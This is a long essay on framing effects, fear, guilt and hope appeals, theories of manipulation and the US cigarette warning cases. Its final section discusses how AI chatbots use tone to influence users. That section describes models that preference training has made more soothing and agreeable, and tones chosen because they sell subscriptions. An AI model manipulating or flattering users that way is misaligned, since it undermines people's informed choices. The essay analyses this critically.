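Only 22% of them chose Program C, although it has the same result as Program A, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. Programs B and D are also equivalent to each other. The certain and risky programs have the same average result, because a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 chance of saving no one saves 200 on average. A student could reasonably prefer either certainty or the gamble, but it is harder to justify preferring certainty when the results are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described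 as deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. And 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people would rather take a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths than accept 400 for certain.

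Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries to study how stress, worry and trust altered the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found the effect again among 1,697 participants who closely matched the US population. It isn't always as large as in 1981, when the share choosing the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points. In an experiment that McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, the same people answered both versions, and the share fell from 71% to 55%. (These figures leave out the nearly half of participants who failed a fairly hard comprehension question.)

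There is similar evidence about medical choices. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reproduce the figures that some of them saw, which give the number of people still alive out of every 100 treated:

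| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Other participants instead saw how many had died by each point. Of the 247 people who saw survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw deaths. The physicians were no less susceptible than the patients. Tversky and Kahneman think that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

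The surgeon's remark is a simpler case because she is describing one operation rather than comparing two. Psychologists call this *attribute framing*, and McKenzie and colleagues report that people reliably rate a treatment higher when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

### The case for calling it an error

Tversky and Kahneman held that rational choice must satisfy *invariance*, the principle that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. They said the principle was so basic that theorists usually assumed it without stating it. Their 1981 article compared a change of frame to a change of viewpoint. A mountain may look taller than its neighbour from one valley and shorter from the next, but a good observer doesn't conclude that the mountains have changed height.

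People could avoid the error by converting every description into a standard form. If all the participants in the lung cancer study had restated deaths as survivors before choosing, the two groups would have been answering the same question. We do this kind of conversion effortlessly when we look at things. A white circle still looks white and round at an angle in poor light. We don't seem to do this conversion automatically when we make choices.

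Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that framing can lead people to choose something plainly worse. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together:

1. Choose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
2. Choose between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the experimenters added up the amounts in advance for a new group, all 86 people chose the better pair. The 73% can't plausibly say they just have different values, since nobody wants to be $10 poorer whatever happens.

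In the disease problem, neither option is worse in this way. The argument that people are making an error there rests on their inconsistent answers, and on Kahneman and Tversky's later report that people who notice the inconsistency are puzzled and wish they could answer consistently. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for this, but a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch did. Among participants who had answered the two versions differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that the versions called for the same answer.

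### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A four-ounce cup holding two ounces of water is both half full and half empty. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that speakers were more likely to call such a cup "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has poured water out, even though the phrase literally means the same as "half full".

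Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, built a theory on findings like this. They call two frames *information equivalent* only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. The two descriptions of the cup are logically equivalent but not information equivalent. If a frame carries relevant information, a rational listener should respond to it.

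An earlier study had found that people give a research team a bigger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects succeeded than when they read that 20 failed. In one of their experiments, Sher and McKenzie told participants that a team with this record was either very impressive or very unimpressive, and asked them to describe the record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes if they had been told the team was impressive. So a manager who hears about successes has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team.

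The surgeon's patient can reason similarly. If the surgeon says that 90% survive, he may infer that this is a high rate for such an operation, or that she thinks he should have it. Both would be relevant to his decision. In an experiment his inference would be mistaken, because the researchers choose the wording at random. But it could still be reasonable outside the laboratory, where speakers rarely choose their words that way.

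Many people seem to accept this reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and included a pie chart to make it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading arguments for and against this made no significant difference. Differently worded arguments might change the percentages, but these results don't support the idea that everyone regards framing effects as a failing.

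There is also some evidence that people who are better at picking up what a speaker implies are more susceptible to framing. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally means that the two are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people reports containing this kind of sentence or its reverse. Participants who did better on a separate test of understanding implications were more likely to conclude that the group used as the standard had more natural ability. We would expect this if the effect came from interpreting speakers rather than from failing to think. But the study described in the report had found that girls and boys performed equally well, so people who were good at interpreting speakers could still draw a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

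Information leakage explains the disease problem less well, because the experimenter describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Even if the wording implies something about the situation, it isn't clear why that implication would favour the certain programme. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how it could.

### "At least 200"

David Mandel defends participants in the disease problem on different grounds. In ordinary conversation, "200 people will be saved" often means that *at least* 200 will. If participants read the programs this way, Program A might save 250 or 300 people, while under Program C at least 400 would die, and possibly 450 or 500. Program A would then be better than Program C, so participants would have good reason to prefer the certain option in one version and not in the other.

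An older result of Anton Kühberger's supports this. When he completed the description of Program A by adding that 400 people would not be saved, which rules out the "at least" reading, the framing effect disappeared. But DeKay gave 477 people a choice between completely described options and still found an effect. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that people read exact sums of money in gambles as minimums, yet gambles produce framing effects too. Mandel's reading may well explain some of the shift in the disease problem, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

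### Preferences that nobody has settled

The principle of invariance assumes that a rational person always has a definite ranking of the options. If you prefer surgery to radiation, a change of wording shouldn't reverse your preference, but you may not have a preference between them. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price above which they wouldn't buy it. If they buy it for $15 one day but not another, neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

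Such uncertainty is easy to understand in the lung cancer case. Radiation is safer at first, and more of its patients are alive after a year, but surgery gives a better chance of living for five years. Even after thinking carefully, a patient might not have a precise view of how much extra risk to accept now for that chance. If he chooses surgery after seeing survival figures but would have chosen radiation had he seen death figures, neither choice is necessarily worse by his own standards.

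The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that responding to frames can be part of being rational. People's values often conflict, as in Sartre's story of a student who must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. The student might feel drawn to leave when he thinks of himself as a citizen, and to stay when he thinks of himself as a son. As McKenzie and colleagues describe Bermúdez's view, someone in his position should be able to look at the choice from both perspectives and consider what each brings out. Bermúdez applies this to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple problems like the one about the disease.

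Bermúdez's view does little to defend a surgeon who gives only the survival rate. He holds that a rational person moves between frames, and the surgeon has offered the patient only one. If the patient has no settled preference, he may not be making a mistake in agreeing to the operation, but the surgeon has still decided the matter for him by her choice of words.

### Levy's argument that nudging gives reasons

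Critics of nudges, such as putting the salad first in a cafeteria, often object that they bypass reasoning. Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that a well-designed nudge usually gives people reasons. In his view, a frame works as an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to take recommendations into account. Nobody thinks you are irrational if you order a dish because the waiter recommended it, even though you wouldn't have ordered it otherwise.

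Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists read about a patient. When asked whether to order a scan, 54% said yes. When told that another doctor had already ordered it, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers considered this a bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence that the scan is worth doing.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, agrees that Levy can describe many nudges as recommendations, but asks whether people respond to them as recommendations. He argues that frames also work when nobody is speaking, for instance when someone considers a hypothetical loss. This isn't decisive, because someone usually wrote the hypothetical case, and readers may treat its wording as chosen. His stronger argument is that people who are responding to evidence should stop when they learn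 it is worthless. Yet he expects that shoppers would still slightly favour products at eye level even if they knew the shop had arranged its shelves at random. A similar experiment could test the surgeon's case by telling patients that a computer had picked the wording at random and seeing whether it still affected them.

But suppose Levy is right about how frames work. Dr Bell, a surgeon, tells her patient Frank that 90% of her patients survive an operation. She knows that 96% survive it at a hospital across town (these figures are invented). She puts it that way because she knows Frank will take 90% to be a good result. Frank draws the natural conclusion and agrees to let her operate.

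Frank has reasoned sensibly from what he heard, so his reasoning hasn't been bypassed. But he has no more reason to choose Dr Bell than he had before, and he has a good reason to ask about the other hospital. Like the man who jumped into the frozen canal, he acts on something that only appears to be a reason.

Levy can accept this, since he says that nudges can undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons, as lies do. But then, even if nudging gives people reasons, a particular nudge may still be dishonest. If Dr Bell engaged Frank's reasoning, we still have to ask whether what she implied was true.

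She might also imply a recommendation she doesn't believe in. If she thought radiation would suit Frank better but wanted to fill her operating list, saying "I recommend surgery" would be a lie. She could give him the same impression by saying "90% survive" in an encouraging voice, and later deny that she had recommended anything.

The argument is strongest if Dr Bell sincerely thinks that Frank should have the operation and that 90% is a good result. Even then, it would be better for her to tell him so. If she openly recommended surgery, he could ask why, how confident she was, and whether other surgeons agreed. He is much less likely to question her choice between two ways of stating a percentage. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises the related worry that people can reason well when someone nudges them, and the nudge's designer can rely on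 that good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

### When the facts differ

The surgeon's two frames are equivalent because Frank can work out the death rate by subtracting the survival rate from 100%. But people also use "framing" to mean choosing which facts to mention, and then the listener may have no way to work out what the speaker left out.

A surgeon could truthfully tell a lung cancer patient that 34 out of 100 surgical patients are alive after five years, compared with 22 out of 100 who had radiation. A radiation specialist could also truthfully say that everyone survives radiation treatment, while 10 in 100 die during or soon after surgery. If the patient heard only one of them, their idea of which treatment was better would depend on which doctor it was, and they couldn't calculate the missing figures from the ones they were given.

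Priya's migraine drug is another example. "It doubles your risk of a clot" and "It causes one extra clot a year among 10,000 people" are both true, but you can't work out the second from the first unless you know how common clots are. McNeil and colleagues also found that more people chose surgery when they saw average life expectancy than when they saw the chances of surviving to particular dates. The two kinds of figure contain different information, so this result doesn't violate invariance.

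Selective emphasis can therefore mislead even someone who has consistent preferences and is unaffected by wording. It also makes the remaining facts more salient, and a patient may reasonably assume that a doctor has mentioned the ones that matter most. But no one can mention everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels might steer shoppers towards thinking about health instead of taste. It would be odd to call the labels manipulative just for leaving out how the food tastes, which shoppers can find out more easily than Frank can find out his chances of living for five years.

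### Whether the lack of a neutral frame is an excuse

Defenders of nudges often point out that a doctor can't avoid framing. She has to give Frank the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she gives both, one has to come first. They argue that since something will influence him anyway, choosing the influence deliberately isn't manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Another passenger is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones would have bumped into people anyway, but that obviously doesn't excuse what he did.

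The story shows that an influence isn't acceptable merely because some influence of that kind was unavoidable, but it doesn't show that choosing a frame on purpose is always wrong. Suppose Jones has to lean one way or the other when the train brakes, and he deliberately leans away from a woman with a broken arm. He can't avoid bumping someone, but his choice is considerate. Similarly, Dr Bell may put the survival rate first because Frank panics and stops listening when he hears about death.

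Choosing at random wouldn't necessarily be better. If Dr Bell gave the survival rate because of a coin toss, and Frank didn't know about the toss, he might still take it as encouragement. He would then be inferring her opinion from something that didn't depend on it.

Defenders of nudges also sometimes overlook how much the doctor can still do. She has to choose some wording, but she can give both figures, say how they compare with those of other hospitals, and tell Frank what she thinks. If she does none of these because she wants the wording to influence him, she can't say that its influence was unavoidable.

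### Framing and consent

A surgeon needs a patient's consent, and framing effects make it less clear what the patient has agreed to. Suppose a patient would accept an operation if told that 90% survive but refuse it if told that 10% die. Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that when a person's consent depends on which of two equally informative descriptions they hear, that consent has no bearing on whether going ahead is permissible.

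That seems too strong if Frank has thought about the operation and has no settled preference. His refusal would depend on the wording just as much as his consent, so neither would determine whether to operate. Dr Bell would have to decide on other grounds, such as what she thought best for him, and Frank would lose his say over the decisions he found hardest.

Eric Chwang took a more moderate position in 2016, arguing that if ignorance can invalidate consent, so can framing effects, but that doctors can solve the problem by removing those effects. The obvious way to try is to give both frames, as in "90 out of 100 people survive and 10 die."

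This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it may not remove the effect, since DeKay's results suggest that a complete description doesn't always do so. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked people how fatty some minced beef was, describing it first as "85% lean" and then as "15% fat", or the other way round. Their answers differed in 45% of cases. The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and pointed out that they were the same, but only 15% of participants changed their ratings.

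McNeil and colleagues hoped that making doctors and patients aware of framing would reduce bias. Holmes and colleagues found that people who recognised that particular sentences had influenced them showed weaker effects, but only when the sentences invoked a stereotype they could discount. So a warning about framing might not help Frank much, because he wouldn't know whether he was too reassured or too frightened.

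If Sher and McKenzie are right about what patients infer from a frame, doctors should also say it openly. Frank shouldn't have to guess from Dr Bell's wording whether 90% is a good result or whether she favours the operation. She could then ask him to explain his decision in his own words, including what might go wrong. If he calls the operation safe and can't remember that some patients die, she should go over the risks again.

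### The verdicts on the surgeon

Suppose Dr Bell gives Frank only the 90% survival rate because she has noticed that more patients agree to the operation when she does this. She thinks the operation is best for him, and 90% is a good result.

The view that manipulation is hidden influence seems to fit this case well, since Frank hears the words but probably doesn't realise that different words would have led him to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists framing among the cases this view handles best. But if Frank agrees because he thinks, "She obviously believes I should have it," the influence is less hidden. So whether this view counts the framing as manipulation depends on which psychological explanation of Frank's agreement is correct.

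On Hanna's version of the bypassing account, the question is whether the frame made Frank deliberate worse. It did if it led him to ignore the risk of dying. But if the death rate would have frightened him so much that he forgot his chances of being alive in five years, the frame may have helped. If his preferences were unsettled and the wording only decided which option he chose, it is hard to say that it made his deliberation better or worse.

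On Noggle's 1996 account, Dr Bell manipulates Frank if she wants the survival rate to make him more confident than she thinks he should be, but not if she thinks he should be about as reassured as it will make him. When she knew that patients did better across town but wanted him to believe otherwise, she was trying to give him a false belief.

Klenk's account most clearly implies that she manipulated Frank. She chose the wording because it gets agreement, without regard to whether it would show him his reasons for having the operation, and that is manipulation even if everything she implied was true. It would not have been manipulation if she had chosen the same words to help a frightened man understand his chances.

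She could instead have said, "Ninety out of a hundred people survive this operation and ten die. That's a good result for surgery of this kind, and I think you should have it." If this is true and she means it, bypassing theorists and Noggle would have little to object to. Klenk would still want to know whether she chose those words only because they were the most effective way to get Frank to sign.

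## What experiments show about appeals to fear, guilt and hope

Dr Lowe's story made Colin give up smoking in a hypothetical example, but experiments can test whether such stories usually work. More importantly here, they can help show whether people respond to the facts that would justify an emotion or only to being stirred up. Suppose researchers showed the video about the fatal blood clot to two groups of migraine patients, and told one group that the yearly risk was 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. If the second group was much less frightened and mostly kept taking the drug, the facts would account for much of the patients' response. If both groups gave up the drug equally often, the video would seem to work only by stirring them up.

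Neither result would show whether anyone had manipulated the patients. Colin reacts the same way to the honest warning and to the story Dr Lowe tells for her fee, so measuring his reaction can't settle the dispute between Noggle and Klenk. People can also respond sensibly to a false claim. But the evidence is relevant to whether emotional appeals bypass deliberation, and to Dow's suggestion that audiences can reason by way of their emotions.

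### Fear

Many researchers who study fear appeals use the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains how it would apply to drivers who text. A driver who sees a warning first judges how bad a crash would be (severity) and how likely they are to have one (susceptibility). If the threat seems serious enough, the driver considers whether putting the phone away would help and whether they could manage it. Under the model, drivers who believe both change their behaviour. Those who doubt either one reduce their fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that they can text safely.

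How strong a fear should be depends roughly on how severe the danger is and how susceptible the person is to it, and the belief that the advice would work connects the fear to the advice. So if Witte is right, people respond partly to considerations that are relevant to what they should do. But the model also predicts that fear can make people less responsive to a real danger. If Colin thought he could never give up smoking, Dr Lowe's story might only make him stop opening the hospital's letters.

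*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. In each sample, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a milder one or none, and the experimenters measured how closely people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the message's advice. On average, those who saw the more frightening message were closer to the advice by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to the advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

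The effect seemed to depend on what the frightening message emphasised:

| Emphasis of the more frightening message | Samples | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 |
| Susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 |
| Severity only | 125 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 17 | 0.12 |

The last figure is small enough to be due to chance, as we would expect if people were responding to the danger and not merely to an alarming tone. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the margins of error for the first and last figures nearly overlap and the last figure comes from only 17 samples.

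In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the strongest fear appeals worked no better than the moderate ones. This also suggests that arousal isn't the whole explanation, since we might otherwise expect more of it to have more effect. But Tannenbaum and colleagues note that the strongest appeals may not have frightened people any more than the moderate ones did. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear, and the researchers leave open the possibility that general arousal or unpleasant feeling explains the results.

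It is also hard to separate facts from emphasis in these experiments. In a Dutch study from 1984, some women read that one woman in fourteen develops breast cancer. Others read the same figure, followed by a reminder that this meant they were at risk too. Tannenbaum and colleagues count the second message as higher in susceptibility, but it adds hardly any new information and mainly makes the risk more salient. Other experiments warned people about diseases the researchers had invented. At most, then, the results show that people respond to what a message tells them about a danger, whether or not it is true.

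Researchers disagree most about what happens when people doubt that they can do anything about the danger. Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) concluded that strong fear changes behaviour most when the message also gives people confidence in the advice (efficacy), and makes them most defensive when it doesn't. Peters, Ruiter and Kok were stricter in *Threatening communication* (2013), accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, which left six. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). They advised against using threats unless pilot studies had shown that the intervention would raise efficacy.

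Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than messages without one (0.21), but that the latter didn't backfire. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages include attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. And a message can leave out the efficacy statement without making people feel helpless if they already know what to do, as most drivers know how to put a phone away.

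*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated two kinds of reassurance that earlier reviews had often combined, telling people that the recommended action works and telling them that they can do it. Across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, fear appeals had an overall effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the appeal said that the action works (0.35) than when it didn't (0.18). Telling people that they could do it made no clear difference. However, only one of the experiments had varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

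This supports the idea that people are weighing reasons, because there is little point in following advice that won't protect you. But Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on the recommended action, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. These messages had an effect of 0.23, no lower than that of messages that didn't mention whether the action works. If people were carefully weighing whether the advice would work, the doubts should have made the messages less persuasive. However, this result rests on just 17 comparisons, and some of the doubts were too mild to be a good reason to ignore the advice, since a condom that sometimes fails is still much better than none.

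There is less evidence about what people actually do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated. Researchers also continue to dispute how well fear appeals work in general. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that they work only in very rare cases, and several other researchers published replies.

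### Guilt

Guilt appeals seem to have a smaller effect. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.19, where g is a version of d that corrects for small samples. That average includes the effect on guilt itself, which was 0.46. The effect on behaviour was 0.16. Results varied a great deal between studies.

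Guilt appeals seem to work less well when they blame the reader. Peng and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 for appeals that only described someone's suffering and 0.08 for those that blamed the reader, though the difference was only marginally significant once they had adjusted for other features of the appeals. In an earlier review of five studies, which Peng and colleagues describe, Daniel O'Keefe similarly found that more explicit guilt appeals persuaded people less (r = −0.26). Guilt is justified only if people are responsible for a wrong, so if readers responded to the facts that would justify their guilt, we might expect appeals to work better when they explain how the reader is responsible.

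One possible explanation is that blame makes people angry. Monique Turner and Stephen Rains, in another review that Peng and colleagues cite, found that guilt appeals raised anger as well as guilt. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people react against persuasion, found that angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). This is only a correlation, and people may also become angry because they already disagree.

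Readers may also have good grounds for rejecting the blame. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, the message presented consumers' use of ordinary printers as a cause of pollution and promoted an environmentally friendly printer. Someone who prints a few letters a month could reasonably think they contributed very little. If that is why they resist, their response fits the facts, and the appeal fails because it is meant to produce more guilt than their printing warrants.

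A third possibility is that appeals without blame work mainly through compassion. A child's hunger is a reason to help whether or not the reader has done anything wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest instead that readers may feel *existential guilt*, which people can feel about others' misfortunes even when they didn't cause them. We can't tell from the averages which emotion led readers to help.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to vary whether readers had really contributed to the harm. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people who had just done something wrong were more likely than others to agree to a request. O'Keefe estimated this effect at r = 0.28, larger than the effect of most guilt appeals. But Peng and colleagues point out that these people may comply for reasons other than guilt. They might just want to repair their reputation, for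 instance.

Guilt appeals, like fear appeals, seem to work better when they give people something they can do. Those that recommended a way to make amends had an average effect of 0.22, compared with −0.20 for those that didn't. However, only three studies tested appeals without a recommendation, and the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. The effects may also be brief, since the one study that measured them more than a week later found roughly none.

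### Hope

There is much less evidence about hope. *Narrative Messages and the Use of Emotional Appeals on Endometriosis Screening Intention* notes that most research on emotional appeals in stories has focused on negative emotions, and historically on fear.

Experimenters also have trouble producing hope. In *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, about 600 people read one of five messages about monitoring wastewater for COVID-19. Two appealed to fear, two to hope, and one gave plain information. The fear appeals made people more afraid than the plain information did (average ratings of 1.73 and 1.36). The hope appeals made people more hopeful than the fear appeals did, but not significantly more hopeful than the plain information did (2.10 and 1.93). So we can't learn much from the experiment about what additional hope does. Perhaps the plain message already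 gave people most of the hope that the facts could support.

*Effects of Prosocial and Hope-Promoting Communication Strategies on COVID-19 Worry and Intentions* calls the earlier research limited and somewhat inconsistent. In one study it describes, people thought hopeful messages about climate change were interesting and effective, but the messages didn't significantly change their intentions. A study of sun safety suggested that hope and confidence in one's own ability might change intentions.

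Interviews give a better idea of what makes people hopeful, but they can't show what that hope leads them to do. In *A qualitative study exploring Malaysian women's preferences for authority or emotional appeals*, one woman said that a message about breast cancer screening gave her hope because it stated that 9 out of 10 women can survive. Her hope seems to have come from a fact that supports it. But the message framed that fact in terms of survival, and she might have felt less hopeful if she had read that 1 in 10 die.

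None of these studies varied the chance of a good outcome. We would want to know whether patients like Ines, hearing the same encouraging story, feel less hopeful when told the chance of success is 5% than when told it is 50%. If they feel just as hopeful, stating the figure clearly may protect them less than recruiters assume.

### Emotions with an unrelated cause

An incidental emotion, like the fear Dr Lowe used to get Colin's signature on the parking petition, is the clearest candidate for an influence that sways people without giving them a reason. The best-known experiment on such emotions looked at mild changes in mood rather than fear. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people surveyed by telephone on rainy days said they were less satisfied with their lives than those surveyed on sunny days. But the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention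 to the weather.

Schwarz and Clore proposed that people treat their mood as information. Someone who feels gloomy while thinking about their life takes the gloom as a sign that life is going badly, and stops doing so once they notice the rain. A person responding to evidence should do the same on learning that the evidence is worthless. If Schwarz and Clore are right, people reason from an incidental emotion and mistake its source, rather than being pushed by it directly. Dr Lowe's tactic would then work best if Colin didn't realise why he was so shaken, which would fit both the hidden-influence view and the trickery account.

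The finding hasn't replicated well. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined the survey answers of more than a million Americans in 2013 and found little sign that the day's weather affected how satisfied they were with their lives. Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine further studies in 2017, in which mood affected such judgements much less, and less consistently, than the original experiment suggested. If there is hardly any effect, it is difficult to test whether noticing its cause makes it go away.

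These replications concern mood and life satisfaction, so strong fear might still affect an unrelated decision. But even Schwarz and Clore, quoted in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, considered the direct effects of emotion "more mental than behavioral". In their view, we can't predict from someone's fear whether they will sell their shares or start running.

An experiment on vaccination shows how fear might spread from one object to another. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used pictures of sick children to draw attention to the dangers of disease, but according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, the pictures increased people's belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The pictures were relevant to whether children should be vaccinated, so the fear, unlike Colin's, wasn't incidental. But they gave no support to the claim about autism. Perhaps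 they made people feel that there was danger around, and some people attached that feeling to the vaccine. This is only one result, though, and other explanations are possible.

### Emotion and fact in the cigarette warning cases

US courts have had to decide whether frightening pictures inform people or only affect their feelings. In 2009, Congress passed a law that listed nine warnings for cigarette packets and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures of the harm smoking does. The warnings would cover the top half of the front and back of each packet. The FDA chose nine pictures in 2011 and added a helpline number for people who wanted to quit.

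The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that rule in 2012 under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies carry its messages. The majority regarded the pictures as attempts to evoke emotion and press smokers into quitting, not as simply factual. The court also held that the FDA hadn't shown that the pictures would reduce smoking, as Judge Don Willett recounts in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026).

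The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven warnings, each with a new picture. This time it said its goal was to improve public understanding of the risks of smoking, not to get people to quit. In 2024, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the warnings were factual even if people reacted strongly to them, and that they didn't violate the First Amendment.

The Fifth Circuit's position fits Dow's account better. A picture of a diseased lung can frighten a smoker by showing what smoking does, so a court can call it both emotional and factual. But a factual appeal can still frighten people too much, as Priya's video did. To tell whether a cigarette warning does this, we would need to know how common the pictured disease is among smokers and whether the picture shows a typical case.

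The FDA's change of purpose would also matter on Klenk's account, though the change may have had as much to do with winning in court as with what the agency hoped smokers would do. Someone looking at a packet couldn't tell from the picture which purpose the agency had.

The new warnings were still on hold in August 2026, for reasons that have little to do with emotion. After losing on the First Amendment, the tobacco companies argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers, and a Texas court postponed the rule. On 18 August the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA was requiring eleven. In a separate 2025 case, a Georgia court had thrown out the whole rule because the FDA hadn't disclosed important data while drafting it.

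The FDA's appeal in the Georgia case was still before the Eleventh Circuit when Willett wrote. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) has asked that court to uphold the Georgia decision. According to its *Philip Morris v. FDA* (2026), WLF focuses its brief on the missing data but also argues that the warnings would fail a proper First Amendment review.

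## How AI systems use emotion and tone to influence people

A chatbot can answer one person briskly and another tenderly, and it can change its tone during a conversation, whereas the warning picture on a cigarette packet is the same for everyone who buys it. This flexibility gives companies more ways to help people take in what they need to know, but also more ways to manipulate them.

Colin's cases distinguished how an influence works, the state it leaves someone in, and the influencer's choice of means. Most chatbot studies measure only one or two of these, so a result may matter a great deal to one theory of manipulation but little to another.

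### Where a chatbot's tone comes from

Modern chatbots run on *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes legal letters, love letters and scripts, so a model can already imitate almost any register. Developers then train it further. In one common method, people compare possible replies, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer replies that soothe them or take their side, the model becomes more soothing and agreeable, whether or not the developer wanted that. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) warn in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that this may also make people more dependent on AI advice.

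Companies also choose a tone deliberately. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. A company that builds a product on a model can add a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users usually don't see. The prompt might tell the model to act as a patient tutor or a devoted girlfriend.

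Some apps also store what users tell them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a woman whose AI companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had told it days earlier, which made her feel that it had really remembered.

Finally, a model's tone depends on what the user has just written. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between users and five models on topics from Reddit. The models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. They had minimal instructions about how to respond, so the difference presumably came from the topic and what the simulated users wrote about it.

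### Helping someone listen, or getting a result

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that her father died last week, and asks whether she has to pay his credit card debt out of her own savings. The chatbot says it is sorry, gives her the short answer, and leaves the details until she asks, since a page of inheritance law might be too much for her. The gentle tone helps her the way a doctor's slower speech helps a panicking patient.

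Suppose the company had tried a hundred tones and kept this one because it sold the most subscriptions. Nadia would read the same words and understand her position equally well, but this would still be manipulation under Klenk's definition, as with Dr Lowe's fee.

Training on people's preferences is harder to classify. Someone comparing two replies may prefer the gentler one because it is easier to follow or just nicer to read, and the training rewards it either way. So knowing that a company used this method doesn't tell us whether the company was helping people listen or only pleasing them.

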